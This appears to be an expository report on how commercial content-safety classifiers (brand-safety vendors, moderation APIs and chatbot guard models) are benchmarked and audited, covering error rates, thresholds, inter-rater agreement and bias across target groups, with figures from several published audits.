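# Public Benchmark Datasets for Auditing Commercial Content-Safety Classifiers

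## What do content-safety classifiers do, and what would a public benchmark of them consist of?

A content-safety classifier is software that scores or labels content as harmful, or as unsuitable for some purpose. The content may be a social media post, a web page, an image, a video, or a message to or from a chatbot. Companies supply this software to advertisers, online platforms and developers of AI systems, who must screen far more material than people could review. Every classifier makes mistakes, and a buyer choosing between two products would want to know how often each errs and whose speech it misjudges. A benchmark, a fixed set of labelled items with rules for scoring, would allow that comparison.

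Advertisers have no such benchmark. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared three vendors' ratings of the same news articles. The vendors often disagreed, but the researchers could not establish which ratings were right because they had no set of human judgements to check them against, and they called for a public one. Researchers have published many labelled datasets for hate speech and chatbot safety, but these use different definitions of harm, and vendors can choose which ones to report results on.

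### Three kinds of product

Advertisers buy brand-safety tools to keep their advertisements away from pages and videos that might embarrass them. Two of the best-known vendors are DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS). The tools take a page's text and metadata, such as its title, and return ratings in categories such as violence, alcohol or terrorism. Smith and colleagues compared three vendors and counted 29 categories at IAS, 17 at DoubleVerify and 10 at Oracle. When a tool wrongly flags a page, such as an article on cancer research that contains the word "breast", the publisher loses revenue and the advertiser loses an audience. One industry estimate put US news publishers' losses from overcautious blocking at $2.8 billion in 2019, when many tools still matched keywords. Failing to flag an unsuitable page or video harms the advertiser. In 2017 AT&T, Pepsi and Verizon pulled their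 advertisements from YouTube after finding them beside extremist or otherwise inappropriate videos.

Moderation services instead check what users post on platforms. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its service lists social networks, online shops, games with chat and news sites with comment sections among the intended users. The platform sends text to the vendor's programming interface and gets back scores for categories such as hate or self-harm. The platform then decides whether to act on the scores, and may delete the post, hold it for a human moderator, put it behind an age barrier or stop recommending it (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, *Lost in Moderation*, 2025). A false alarm here silences a speaker, and a miss leaves the target of abuse unprotected. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was handling 500 million requests a day in 2021. Google is now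 retiring it, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes platforms replacing it with large language models.

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems use guard models to screen what users ask and what the system answers. Many are free to download, including Qwen3Guard, which is documented in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It classifies a user's prompt, alone or together with the reply, as safe, controversial or unsafe, and gives a category of harm. For replies, it also indicates whether the chatbot refused. A false alarm leaves someone with a legitimate question without an answer. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for Taiwan, reports that false alarms also raised the developers' maintenance costs in deployment. A miss lets dangerous instructions through, and the person harmed may be someone outside the conversation.

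### One article, from page text to bid

Suppose a newspaper publishes a sober report of a fatal shooting. A brand-safety vendor's software collects the text and title, then uses language models and hand-written rules to assign a risk level in each category. Quantcast's *Glossary of DV Segment IDs*, a guide for advertisers who use DoubleVerify's ratings, defines violent content as high risk if the page promotes violence or treats it irresponsibly, medium risk if it discusses violence in news or entertainment, and low risk if it discusses violence in educational or scientific material. The shooting report would therefore be rated medium risk, and more careful writing would not lower the rating.

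These tiers resemble an industry standard, GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework*, which rates breaking news about crime or death as medium risk and news features on the same subjects as low risk. GARM, an alliance of advertisers, agencies and platforms, closed in August 2024 after the social network X sued. Products still use its scheme. For example, IAS offers advertisers a segment named "Crime - Medium Risk - News", and Teads' *IAS Brand Suitability Taxonomy* warns that excluding it will probably raise the share of blocked advertisements on news sites.

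The advertiser chooses in advance which ratings to avoid, using the software that buys advertising space on its behalf (a demand-side platform). Google's platform, Display & Video 360, has a setting to "block high and medium-risk" DoubleVerify tiers. When a reader opens the shooting report, an automatic auction for the advertising space begins. The platform checks the page's rating and does not bid, because the rating is "medium". The ratings pass between servers, where outsiders cannot see them. Smith and colleagues could collect ratings only from sites whose publishers had also connected the vendors' tools to their own advertising software, which exposes the ratings in the reader's browser.

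A new page may not have a rating yet. According to Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*, the platform sends an unfamiliar address to IAS, usually gets a classification within 24 hours, and does not bid in the meantime. Breaking news can therefore lose bids during its first hours, regardless of its content. Blocking can also happen after the auction. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* shows a vendor's software using a picture of clouds to cover an advertisement that had already won its place on the *New York Times* front page.

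Whether the tool was wrong to flag the shooting report depends on which definition applies. Under DoubleVerify's definitions it made no mistake, and the advertiser got what it asked for. A moderation service uses a different standard. Microsoft's note rates violent terms in journalistic contexts at severity 0, "safe", but Microsoft's more detailed definitions rate references to known mass shootings as medium, even when the text does not endorse them.

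### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark therefore needs a policy, a written definition of what counts as harmful or unsuitable, with its categories and exceptions. It also needs items to classify, such as articles for brand-safety tools, posts for moderation services, and prompts and replies for guard models. Each item has a reference label, the judgement people made about it under the policy. Finally, the benchmark needs a scoring rule that turns a product's outputs and the reference labels into numbers.

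The scoring rule can change the result. IAS typically rates an article by category and gives no overall verdict, so to compare it with the other vendors, Smith and colleagues counted an article as unsafe if IAS had flagged it in any category. Under that rule, a vendor with 29 categories has more chances to flag an article than a vendor with 10. Hartmann and colleagues faced a similar problem with moderation services. They chose the categories that best matched each dataset's definition of hate speech and used the highest score among them.

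Once each output and each label is reduced to yes or no, every item falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented for illustration and assume 1,000 pages, of which 100 are harmful under the policy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (correct) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

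The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable pages that the classifier flags (45 / 900, or 5%). The miss rate is the share of harmful pages that it lets through (20 / 100, or 20%). *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, uses the same two rates. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are harmful (80 / 125, or 64%). Unlike the other two rates, it depends on how common harmful pages are.

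Accuracy, the share of all pages that the classifier gets right, is 93.5% here, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 90%. Researchers often report the F1 score instead, which combines precision with the share of harmful pages caught and ignores the 855 harmless pages correctly left unflagged. For these counts, F1 is 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 45 + 20), or about 71%.

### Thresholds

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which an item is flagged. If the owner of the imaginary classifier lowered the threshold, the software might catch 90 of the harmful pages but flag 135 of the acceptable ones. The miss rate would halve to 10%, the false-alarm rate would triple to 15%, and precision would drop to 40%, even though the underlying model had not changed.

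*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety filter for Bangla-language chatbots, has two such settings. It normally refuses a prompt whose unsafe score reaches 0.43, but a second profile refuses at 0.35 for customers who want to catch more. Microsoft advises a stricter setting for children's games than for adult ones. The threshold can be harder to see in guard models because many print only "safe" or "unsafe", but *TWGuard* explains that a score can be recovered from the probability the model gave to that first word.

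A badly chosen threshold can make a classifier perform poorly even when its scores rank content fairly well. Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective API on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of subtly hateful and harmless statements. Perspective scored a hateful statement higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time. But at the threshold used in the test, it missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Moving the threshold also has limits. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that full automation would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech in every language studied. The same models still ranked posts well enough to help decide which ones human reviewers should read first.

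### Agreement

Before trusting reference labels, one needs to know whether the people who assigned them agreed. Raw percentages mislead when most items are acceptable, since two people who say "safe" to nearly everything will agree nearly always. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

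Suppose two raters each judge 100 articles and each call 10 of them unsafe, but only 5 of those are the same articles. They disagree on 10 articles, or 10% of the total. Two ratings drawn at random from their pooled 200 would differ about 18% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.18, or roughly 0.45. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.8 is the recommended minimum, and 0.67 is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. Smith and colleagues treated vendors as the raters and found that alpha for the overall ratings was below 0.67 for every pair. Even a high alpha would not have shown that the vendors' ratings were correct, because two tools can make the same mistake.

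### Accuracy and bias

A classifier can have low error rates overall and still treat some people much worse than others. If 100 of the 900 acceptable pages in the earlier example are about Muslims and account for 25 of the 45 false alarms, the false-alarm rate is 25% for those pages and 2.5% for the other 800, while overall accuracy is still 93.5%. Bias here means that the false-alarm rate or the miss rate differs by the group the content is about, the speaker's dialect or the language.

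Such gaps can be very large. On ToxiGen, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless. The standard example for dialect is African-American English, which classifiers have tended to mistake for abuse. Language also matters because vendors test in only some languages. Microsoft, for example, trained and tested its text models in eight and says that error rates may vary in others.

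A higher error rate for one group doesn't necessarily show bias, because the test statements about that group may include more borderline cases. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a second test with pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the group they named. Any difference in score within a pair had to come from the group's name.

### Why vendors' own figures cannot be compared

Google reports that YouTube is 99% "brand safe" for the advertisements its measure covers. Trained third-party raters judge a daily sample of 1,000 advertisement views against Google's own policy, and Google calculates the share of views that were on unsafe videos. An auditor for the Media Rating Council, an industry body, has checked the process. But the figure is neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. In the invented example above, 20 of the 875 pages left open to advertising were harmful, so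 the tool would score almost 98% safe by the same calculation, even though it missed a fifth of the harmful pages. The calculation also leaves out the 45 acceptable pages that the tool wrongly flagged.

For *Unproven Brand Suitability Tools Threaten Advertiser Confidence in News* (2026), DoubleVerify instead asked more than 25 advertisers about news content that newer rivals had rated low risk. It reported that the advertisers considered the content unsuitable in 92% of cases. This may well show that the rivals are too lenient for those advertisers, but it does not give an error rate for DoubleVerify's own ratings or cover pages that DoubleVerify flags and advertisers would have accepted. Microsoft publishes no general accuracy figure for its moderation service because, it says, there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy". It tells customers to test the service on their own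 data.

Guard models have far more published scores, but these are no easier to compare. Meta's Llama Guard 3 averages an F1 score of 79.4 on English prompts in the Qwen Team's tables, while *RealGuard* (2026) reports 68.8 for it, using different data and a different version of F1. The Qwen Team's average covers seven datasets, on which the model's scores range from 53.8 to 99.5.

The Qwen Team's results for its own model, Qwen3Guard, show how much the threshold and policy matter. The model has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" items as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. Switching the largest version from strict to loose raises its score on the ToxicChat dataset from 68.9 to 82.8 but lowers its score on the Aegis dataset from 91.4 to 76.0. The headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each dataset, which a customer screening live traffic could not do. In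 either mode alone, the seven scores average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 listed in the same table for a competitor, PolyGuard.

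## How often do brand-safety vendors disagree, and does that show who is wrong?

Smith and colleagues found 583 news articles with ratings from exactly two of the three vendors they studied. The two vendors disagreed on 22.98% of these articles, with one rating the article safe for advertising and the other unsafe. This disagreement does not show which vendor was wrong, or that either was, since each uses its own definitions.

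### Collecting the ratings

Smith and colleagues visited the 250 most popular sites on a list of news domains and found 55 whose pages exposed ratings from at least one vendor. An anonymous publisher supplied articles from four more sites. The researchers dropped two non-English sites and six that always sent visitors to a subscription page, which left 51. Their software fetched 4,352 articles and found ratings on 3,219. IAS and DoubleVerify store many ratings as numeric codes, so the team used a demand-side platform's records to translate them.

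Of the 3,219 articles, 1,416 (43.99%) had an unsafe rating from at least one vendor. The share was 52% on general and breaking-news sites and 33% on specialised sites, such as those covering business or entertainment. IAS rated all 76 *Daily Mail* articles in the sample unsafe and all 41 articles from the investment site investors.com safe.

IAS looks the strictest of the three. It flagged 54% of the articles it rated, against 36% for DoubleVerify and 22% for Oracle. But the vendors mostly rated different sites, so differences between the articles may explain some of the gap. On *Forbes*, where all three rated nearly the same articles, IAS flagged 43%, DoubleVerify 29% and Oracle 24%.

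### Overall ratings and categories

The table shows how often the vendors' overall ratings differed, and how often they differed on a single category such as crime or terrorism.

| Vendors | Articles compared | Overall ratings differed | Alpha | Category ratings differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAS and Oracle | 329 | 29.8% | 0.42 | 141 of 216 |
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14.1% | 0.53 | 51 of 95 |
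| IAS and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37.2% | 0.19 | 32 of 48 |
| All three | 89 | 41.6% | 0.35 | 7 of 10 |

The disagreement rate is 41.6% for all three vendors and 22.98% for two, mostly because a third rating gives every article another chance of a conflict. When three yes-or-no ratings are not unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so the average pair disagreed on about 28% of these 89 articles.

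Different levels of caution explain only part of the disagreement. IAS rated 21 articles safe that Oracle rated unsafe, which wouldn't happen if IAS were simply a stricter version of Oracle. The vendors also look for different things. IAS flagged 186 articles for politics, a category neither competitor has, and DoubleVerify flagged more than 100 for celebrity gossip.

Smith and colleagues therefore also compared individual categories, pairing them only where the names clearly matched. For example, they did not pair IAS's "Drugs" with DoubleVerify's "Drug Abuse", because abuse is a narrower and more serious subject. They counted two vendors as agreeing if both flagged an article, even at different risk levels. The vendors still conflicted in 231 of 369 comparisons (62.6%). This percentage excludes the many articles that every vendor considered safe for the category, so it isn't comparable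 to the overall figures. Alpha includes those articles, and it passed the minimum of 0.67 in only two of 19 category comparisons. Agreement on hate speech was among the lowest. IAS and Oracle conflicted on 27 of the 31 articles that either had flagged (alpha 0.19).

IAS's ratings also conflicted with each other. IAS has separate categories called "Adult" and "Sexual Content". It flagged 179 articles in at least one of them, but rated 155 of those safe in the other. It rated twelve articles about rape, sexual assault or sex trafficking safe in one category and medium or high risk in the other. IAS may define the two categories differently, but an advertiser who relied on only one would have missed some of those articles.

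### What a disagreement proves

If IAS and Oracle did apply the same policy, each article would have one right answer, and exactly one vendor would be wrong whenever they disagreed. They disagreed on 29.8% of articles, so their error rates would add up to at least 29.8%, and at least one vendor would be wrong on 14.9% or more. The ratings would not show how the errors were divided between them, and one vendor could be right every time.

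The vendors do not share a policy. GARM, which maintained common definitions, has closed, and the Media Rating Council audits some of the tools under guidelines that do not define unsafe content. Vendors may also define the same category differently. One might apply "hate speech" to any report of a racist attack, and another only to pages that themselves attack a group. They would disagree about the report, but neither would be wrong under its own rules.

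Agreement between vendors doesn't show that they are right, because their tools can share a weakness. An earlier study by Adalytics, an advertising research company, found that one of Oracle's tools had flagged an *Economist* article on molecular biology for death and injury, probably because biologists use the term "programmed cell death". A second tool with the same weakness would have agreed with Oracle's, and both would have been wrong.

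Some ratings are wrong under any plausible policy. IAS rated an article about a software update for Samsung Galaxy phones as high risk for drugs, and Smith and colleagues found nothing in the text to explain the rating. DoubleVerify did not flag an article on the exploding Hezbollah pagers for death and injury, although the article reported 9 dead and 2,750 injured. Oracle flagged a *New Yorker* article about Black identity for crime. The researchers found clear mistakes by all three vendors, but a handful of examples is not enough to estimate an error rate. Oracle's rating of the *New Yorker* article may reflect bias, but the researchers had too few articles on similar subjects to investigate.

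### How far the results reach

Publishers that expose their ratings may differ from those that do not. All 89 articles with three ratings came from *Forbes*, as did all 94 that allow a comparison of IAS and DoubleVerify, so the lowest alpha in the table is based on one business magazine.

The researchers built an overall verdict for IAS that also counts low-risk flags, but many advertisers avoid only medium and high risks. In the category comparisons with Oracle, IAS alone flagged an article 66 times, and 39 of those flags were low risk. These 39 conflicts would disappear for an advertiser who tolerates low risk, but some cases where both vendors flagged an article would become conflicts.

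The ratings are not recent either. Smith and colleagues give no collection date, but the pager attacks were in September 2024, and the article's casualty count is from the first day. Oracle closed its advertising business at the end of that month, so its tool is no longer for sale. The other two vendors still sell theirs. DoubleVerify lists brand suitability among its products in 2026, and Integral Ad Science's *IAS Enhancements to Context Control Avoidance* (2025) announces changes to its page-avoidance product. A new test might give different results for both.

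### Adalytics' observations and the vendors' replies

In its earlier study, last updated in February 2021, Adalytics collected safety labels from public archives of web pages. Oracle's Grapeshot tool labelled 30.3% of the *New York Times* articles in the sample unsafe. Another Oracle tool, Moat, labelled 21.4% of articles in the *Economist* unsafe, including 77% of its obituaries. Moat labelled all the magazine's cartoons safe, even one with a Nazi symbol and the words "white power", which suggests that it analysed only the page's text.

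The study also compared Moat with a Comscore tool on 25,730 *Wall Street Journal* articles, and the two agreed on 58.7% of them. Two yes-or-no ratings can differ by chance at most half the time, so alpha here cannot be higher than about 0.18. This sample is much larger than any Smith and colleagues had for a pair of vendors, but it also comes from a single publication.

Adalytics warned that the archives may hold an unrepresentative selection of articles and that it had inferred the meaning of the labels from their names. Such inference proved to be a real risk in another part of the study, where Adalytics took some strings of code for lists of keywords that particular advertisers wanted to avoid, and IAS replied that they were not. In that reply, which Adalytics placed at the top of the article, IAS does not dispute the comparison of Moat and Comscore.

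The later study, Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology*, appeared in August 2024. A multinational company had asked Adalytics to review its advertising after suppliers told it that its campaigns were 100% brand safe. Marketers from several large companies picked out pages they considered unsuitable, mostly on Fandom, which hosts user-written wikis. Adalytics found ads from hundreds of well-known brands on such pages, some of which had racial slurs or pornographic phrases in their titles. Some ads carried billing codes that appeared to show the advertiser had paid for DoubleVerify's or IAS's brand-safety service.

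Adalytics also read IAS's ratings of individual pages. IAS rated a page whose title was a racial slur as "very low" risk in all seven categories, including hate speech and offensive language. It rated a CNN article about a space capsule as high risk for adult content and an article about pumpkin spice lattes as medium risk for alcohol. It also rated the home page of the *Washington Post* as medium risk for violence at least once in ten of the twelve months from April 2023.

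Adalytics searched for offensive pages and did not estimate how common such placements or ratings were. It also could not see the advertisers' settings, and the vendors' replies focused on this. DoubleVerify's *Upholding Accuracy* (2024) calls the results "entirely manufactured". It explains that an advertiser can put a publisher such as Fandom on a list of exceptions, which overrides the page's rating, or can choose to monitor unsuitable pages without blocking them. Integral Ad Science's *An Update for Customers and Partners Following a Recent Adalytics Report* makes the same point about monitoring. Both companies also said that Adalytics had confused code that serves publishers with code that serves advertisers.

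These replies weaken the evidence about placements, because an advertisement can appear beside a racist page that the classifier caught if the advertiser chose not to block anything there. But an advertiser's settings cannot explain why IAS gave a "very low" rating to a page with a slur in its title. DoubleVerify said its preliminary analysis found all the content correctly classified, but it published neither its ratings of the pages nor the definitions it used, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

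The objection about publishers' code also applies to Smith and colleagues, who read their ratings from the same kind of code. If a vendor gave advertisers different ratings than it gave publishers, both studies would have measured the wrong ratings. Neither reply says that the ratings differ. Advertisers could check by comparing the ratings page by page, but several told Adalytics that their vendors do not report ratings for individual pages.

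### A public dataset of labelled videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a public brand-safety benchmark, a set of 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. It has 500 videos for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers must avoid by law. Human reviewers labelled 823 videos as belonging to their category and 677 as not. About a third of the videos are in English, and the rest are in about a dozen other languages, most often Arabic, Spanish and Japanese.

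Professional reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video. They recorded whether it belonged to the category and whether the evidence was in the text, the pictures or the speech. A senior colleague then checked a sample of their decisions. Levi and colleagues used the labels to test six general-purpose AI models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but no vendor's brand-safety tool. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

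Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the highest F1 score among the models, at 0.91, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.87. The human reviewers scored 0.98 but cost $974, against $56 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two models made very different kinds of mistakes, which the F1 scores don't show. The published precision and miss rates imply that Gemini missed about 2% of the risky videos and wrongly flagged about 23% of the acceptable ones, while GPT-4o missed about 17% and wrongly flagged about 7%. A video creator who depends on advertising would be better off with GPT-4o, despite its lower score.

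The dataset's high share of risky videos also inflates the models' precision. Risky videos make up 55% of the dataset, and 84% of Gemini's flags were correct. If only 5% of videos were risky, the same error rates would give Gemini a precision of about 19%.

The human score of 0.98 measures how often the senior colleague upheld the reviewers' decisions, not how often independent reviewers agreed. In one case, a reviewer decided that a video about a fictional serial killer did not belong under death and injury. All six models disagreed, and the senior colleague sided with them. Since that colleague checked only a sample, similar mistakes may remain in the labels. Levi and colleagues also say that the models did worse on non-English videos, but they give no scores by language.

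All four authors work for Zefr, a company that sells brand-safety ratings for videos on social platforms. Zefr publishes the dataset and the test instructions on its website, so outsiders can inspect the labels. Neither DoubleVerify nor IAS has done this for the ratings in dispute. But Zefr chose the categories and the videos, and its staff supplied the judgements. If Zefr trained its own product on similar judgements, that product would have an advantage on the benchmark over competitors that define the categories differently.

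The dataset cannot settle the disputes over news articles because it contains no articles. Its labels also have no risk levels, so auditors cannot use it to test the distinction between medium and low risk, which decides whether many advertisers bid on a news page. Before releasing the dataset, Zefr also left out extremely graphic and explicit videos, which are some of the content that advertisers most want to avoid.

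## What have audits with labelled data found about moderation services?

Smith and colleagues showed that brand-safety vendors disagreed, but could not show which of them was wrong. Auditors of moderation services can identify mistakes because researchers have published large sets of posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. An auditor sends these posts to a commercial service and counts its mistakes. In the main audits, the services missed much of the hate speech that contained no slurs and wrongly flagged many harmless statements about minorities. Both error rates varied greatly with the dataset and the threshold.

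### Error rates at five services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. They used four English-language datasets. Civil Comments contains online comments averaging 48 words, while HateXplain contains shorter posts, many of them openly abusive. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults in real posts, and ToxiGen is partly machine-written.

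The table gives each service's false-alarm rate, followed by its miss rate, in per cent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
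| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 3.3 / 56.0 (corrected) |
| Perspective API | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

The published false positive and false negative rates for OpenAI on ToxiGen (5.6% and 33.2%) are probably misprinted. Half of the dataset is hateful, so those rates would mean an accuracy of 80.6%, but the same table reports 70.3%. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% would fit that accuracy. *Watching the Watchers*, a smaller 2024 audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, reports almost the same digits (33.2% and 56.0%). If the correction is right, OpenAI's service missed more of ToxiGen's hateful statements than Amazon's or Google's did.

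Labels show whether a service tends to flag harmless comments or miss hateful ones. On Civil Comments, Google's service flagged about 78% of all comments and Perspective about 41%. Those rates alone show only that Google's service was stricter. The labels show that it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless comments and missed almost no hateful ones. Perspective rarely flagged a harmless comment but missed a fifth of the hateful ones. A newspaper that wants lively debate and a company that runs a children's game could reasonably choose different services on this evidence.

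In the 2024 audit, Amazon's service and Perspective separated hateful from harmless comments almost perfectly on Civil Comments but much less well on the other three datasets, possibly because their developers had trained them on Civil Comments or similar data. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, published Civil Comments, and Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had trained its service on Jigsaw's data too.

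### Errors by target group

For most groups, Hartmann and colleagues report the chance that a service scores a hateful item above a harmless one, rather than how often the service erred. A result of 50% is no better than guessing. For each group, half of the test items concern that group and half come from the dataset as a whole. The results for ToxiGen, in per cent, were as follows.

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
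|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80 | 75 | 65 | 86 | 85 |
| Black | 68 | 66 | 66 | 87 | 75 |
| Disabled | 80 | 41 | 68 | 93 | 82 |
| Female | 86 | 76 | 71 | 82 | 90 |
| Jewish | 77 | 49 | 64 | 86 | 81 |
| Latinx | 71 | 73 | 57 | 86 | 72 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 69 | 57 | 49 | 86 | 73 |
| Muslim | 75 | 50 | 61 | 85 | 86 |

Google's scores were useless for statements about Jewish, Muslim and disabled people, and Microsoft's were useless for statements about LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's service ranked statements well for every group, so its many misses on ToxiGen came largely from its threshold. Four of the five services did best on statements about women, while OpenAI's did worst on them, although the sample contained only 202 such statements.

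Google's service wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. Hartmann and colleagues put its false-alarm rate as high as 99% for the worst-affected groups. Google's 16 categories may be part of the reason, because they include "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Politics", which can all apply to harmless statements. The researchers wrote in 2024 that they still found too many false alarms after trying different combinations of categories, but could not entirely rule out an error of their own.

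Most services also often missed hate speech against disabled people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that training data contains too few examples of it.

### Swapping one identity term for another

The paired-sentence test that Hartmann and colleagues ran isolates the effect of a group's name in four steps:

1. Take a sentence that names a minority group, such as "Being Muslim is fun".
2. Replace only the group's name with a majority counterpart from a fixed list of 34 pairs, which gives "Being Christian is fun".
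3. Send both sentences to the service and subtract the minority sentence's score from the majority sentence's score.
4. Average the differences over many sentences for each group and each service.

In this example, the five services' scores averaged 0.42 with "Muslim" and 0.36 with "Christian", a difference of −0.06. Nothing else in the sentence changed, so the word "Muslim" must have raised the score relative to "Christian". The minority group can also get the lower score, as when "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33.

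The researchers built 25,738 pairs from very short template sentences and 9,190 from real HateXplain posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of every service in both sets. The effect was especially strong for "gay", with an average difference of −0.24. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to Jewish and Muslim terms in harmless sentences. Terms for women and Black people had small effects, and terms for Latin American people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. The templates contained no terms for disability, so the test provides little evidence about bias against disabled people.

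The method assumes that a swap leaves the rest of the meaning unchanged, which is true of the templates but not of every real post. One HateXplain sentence claims that Jews run the government and want to control the masses. If "christians" replaces the reference to Jews, the sentence no longer repeats an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and a good classifier should give it a lower score.

The test can also miss a problem that affects both groups. Google's service had very high false-alarm rates for statements about Muslims, yet "Muslim" barely raised its scores compared with "Christian". Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words, such as "Islam", caused the false alarms. A service that reacted to any mention of religion would also show little difference, because both terms would raise its scores equally. Finally, the test measures differences in scores rather than error rates, and a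 rise of 0.06 causes a false alarm only if it moves a harmless sentence past the threshold.

### Implicit hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Implicit hate belittles a group without slurs or open abuse. One ToxiGen statement links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The services missed 36% to 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and 22% to 55% of those in SBIC. On HateXplain, where the abuse is more explicit, they missed 4% to 21%. SBIC consists of real posts, so ToxiGen's partly artificial text cannot explain the whole difference.

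Hartmann and colleagues looked for the causes of errors by masking words in misclassified posts and measuring how the scores changed. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "islam" contributed most to false alarms, and positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" contributed to misses. Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain and sorted them by cause.

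Counter-speech, which criticises hate speech and may quote it, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's false alarms and none of Google's or Perspective's. Neutral mentions of a group often made up a larger share, including 27% of Microsoft's. These percentages are shares of false alarms, not error rates. They don't show how likely a service is to flag counter-speech, because nobody counted how much of it the services correctly left alone.

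Some of the errors in the audit's tables are probably labelling mistakes in the datasets. The two readers considered 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms hateful and were unsure about another 11%. They also judged 7% to 12% of each service's supposed misses to be harmless.

### Twitch's chat filter

Twitch, a live-streaming platform, offers its streamers a chat filter called AutoMod. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it on channels that only they could see. One automated account posted messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held back and in which category. The researchers set the hate-speech filters to their strictest level and sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets.

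| Dataset | Hateful messages missed | Benign messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

AutoMod's result on DynaHate is the worst of the four, even though it caught the most hate there. It blocked 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the benign ones, so it was no more likely to block a hateful message than a benign one. DynaHate was designed to fool classifiers, and ordinary chat would be easier to classify.

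Shukla and colleagues also tested each filter on the kind of hate it is meant to catch. The filter for misogyny caught 19%, the one for sexuality and gender 17.5%, the one for race, ethnicity and religion 12.3%, and the one for disability 10.6%.

AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hate. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Some messages disappeared before they reached AutoMod, apparently because Twitch blocks certain words everywhere. This earlier step accounted for 37% of the anti-Black hate that Twitch caught in SBIC and DynaHate, but only 6% of the antisemitic hate. Most of that difference probably comes from the n-word, which was very common among these messages.

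Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means to empower or show affection. To test whether AutoMod follows this rule, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and used GPT-4o to write harmless sentences containing them, such as one saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because these phrases were likely to trigger the filter, the 16% in the table is a better guide to how AutoMod treats benign messages in general.

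The datasets' labels do not follow Twitch's policy, so some of AutoMod's apparent misses may be jokes or insults that Twitch permits. But the researchers also had several general-purpose language models classify a sample of the same messages using Twitch's guidelines. The models' classifications matched the labels better than AutoMod's did, which suggests that differences in policy explain only part of AutoMod's poor result.

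### When systems score identical hate speech

In some audits, researchers write their own test sentences. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to act against the group. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, with exactly the same phrases used for every group. The study added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences and scored everything with seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Jigsaw, and four general-purpose language models that companies have since replaced.

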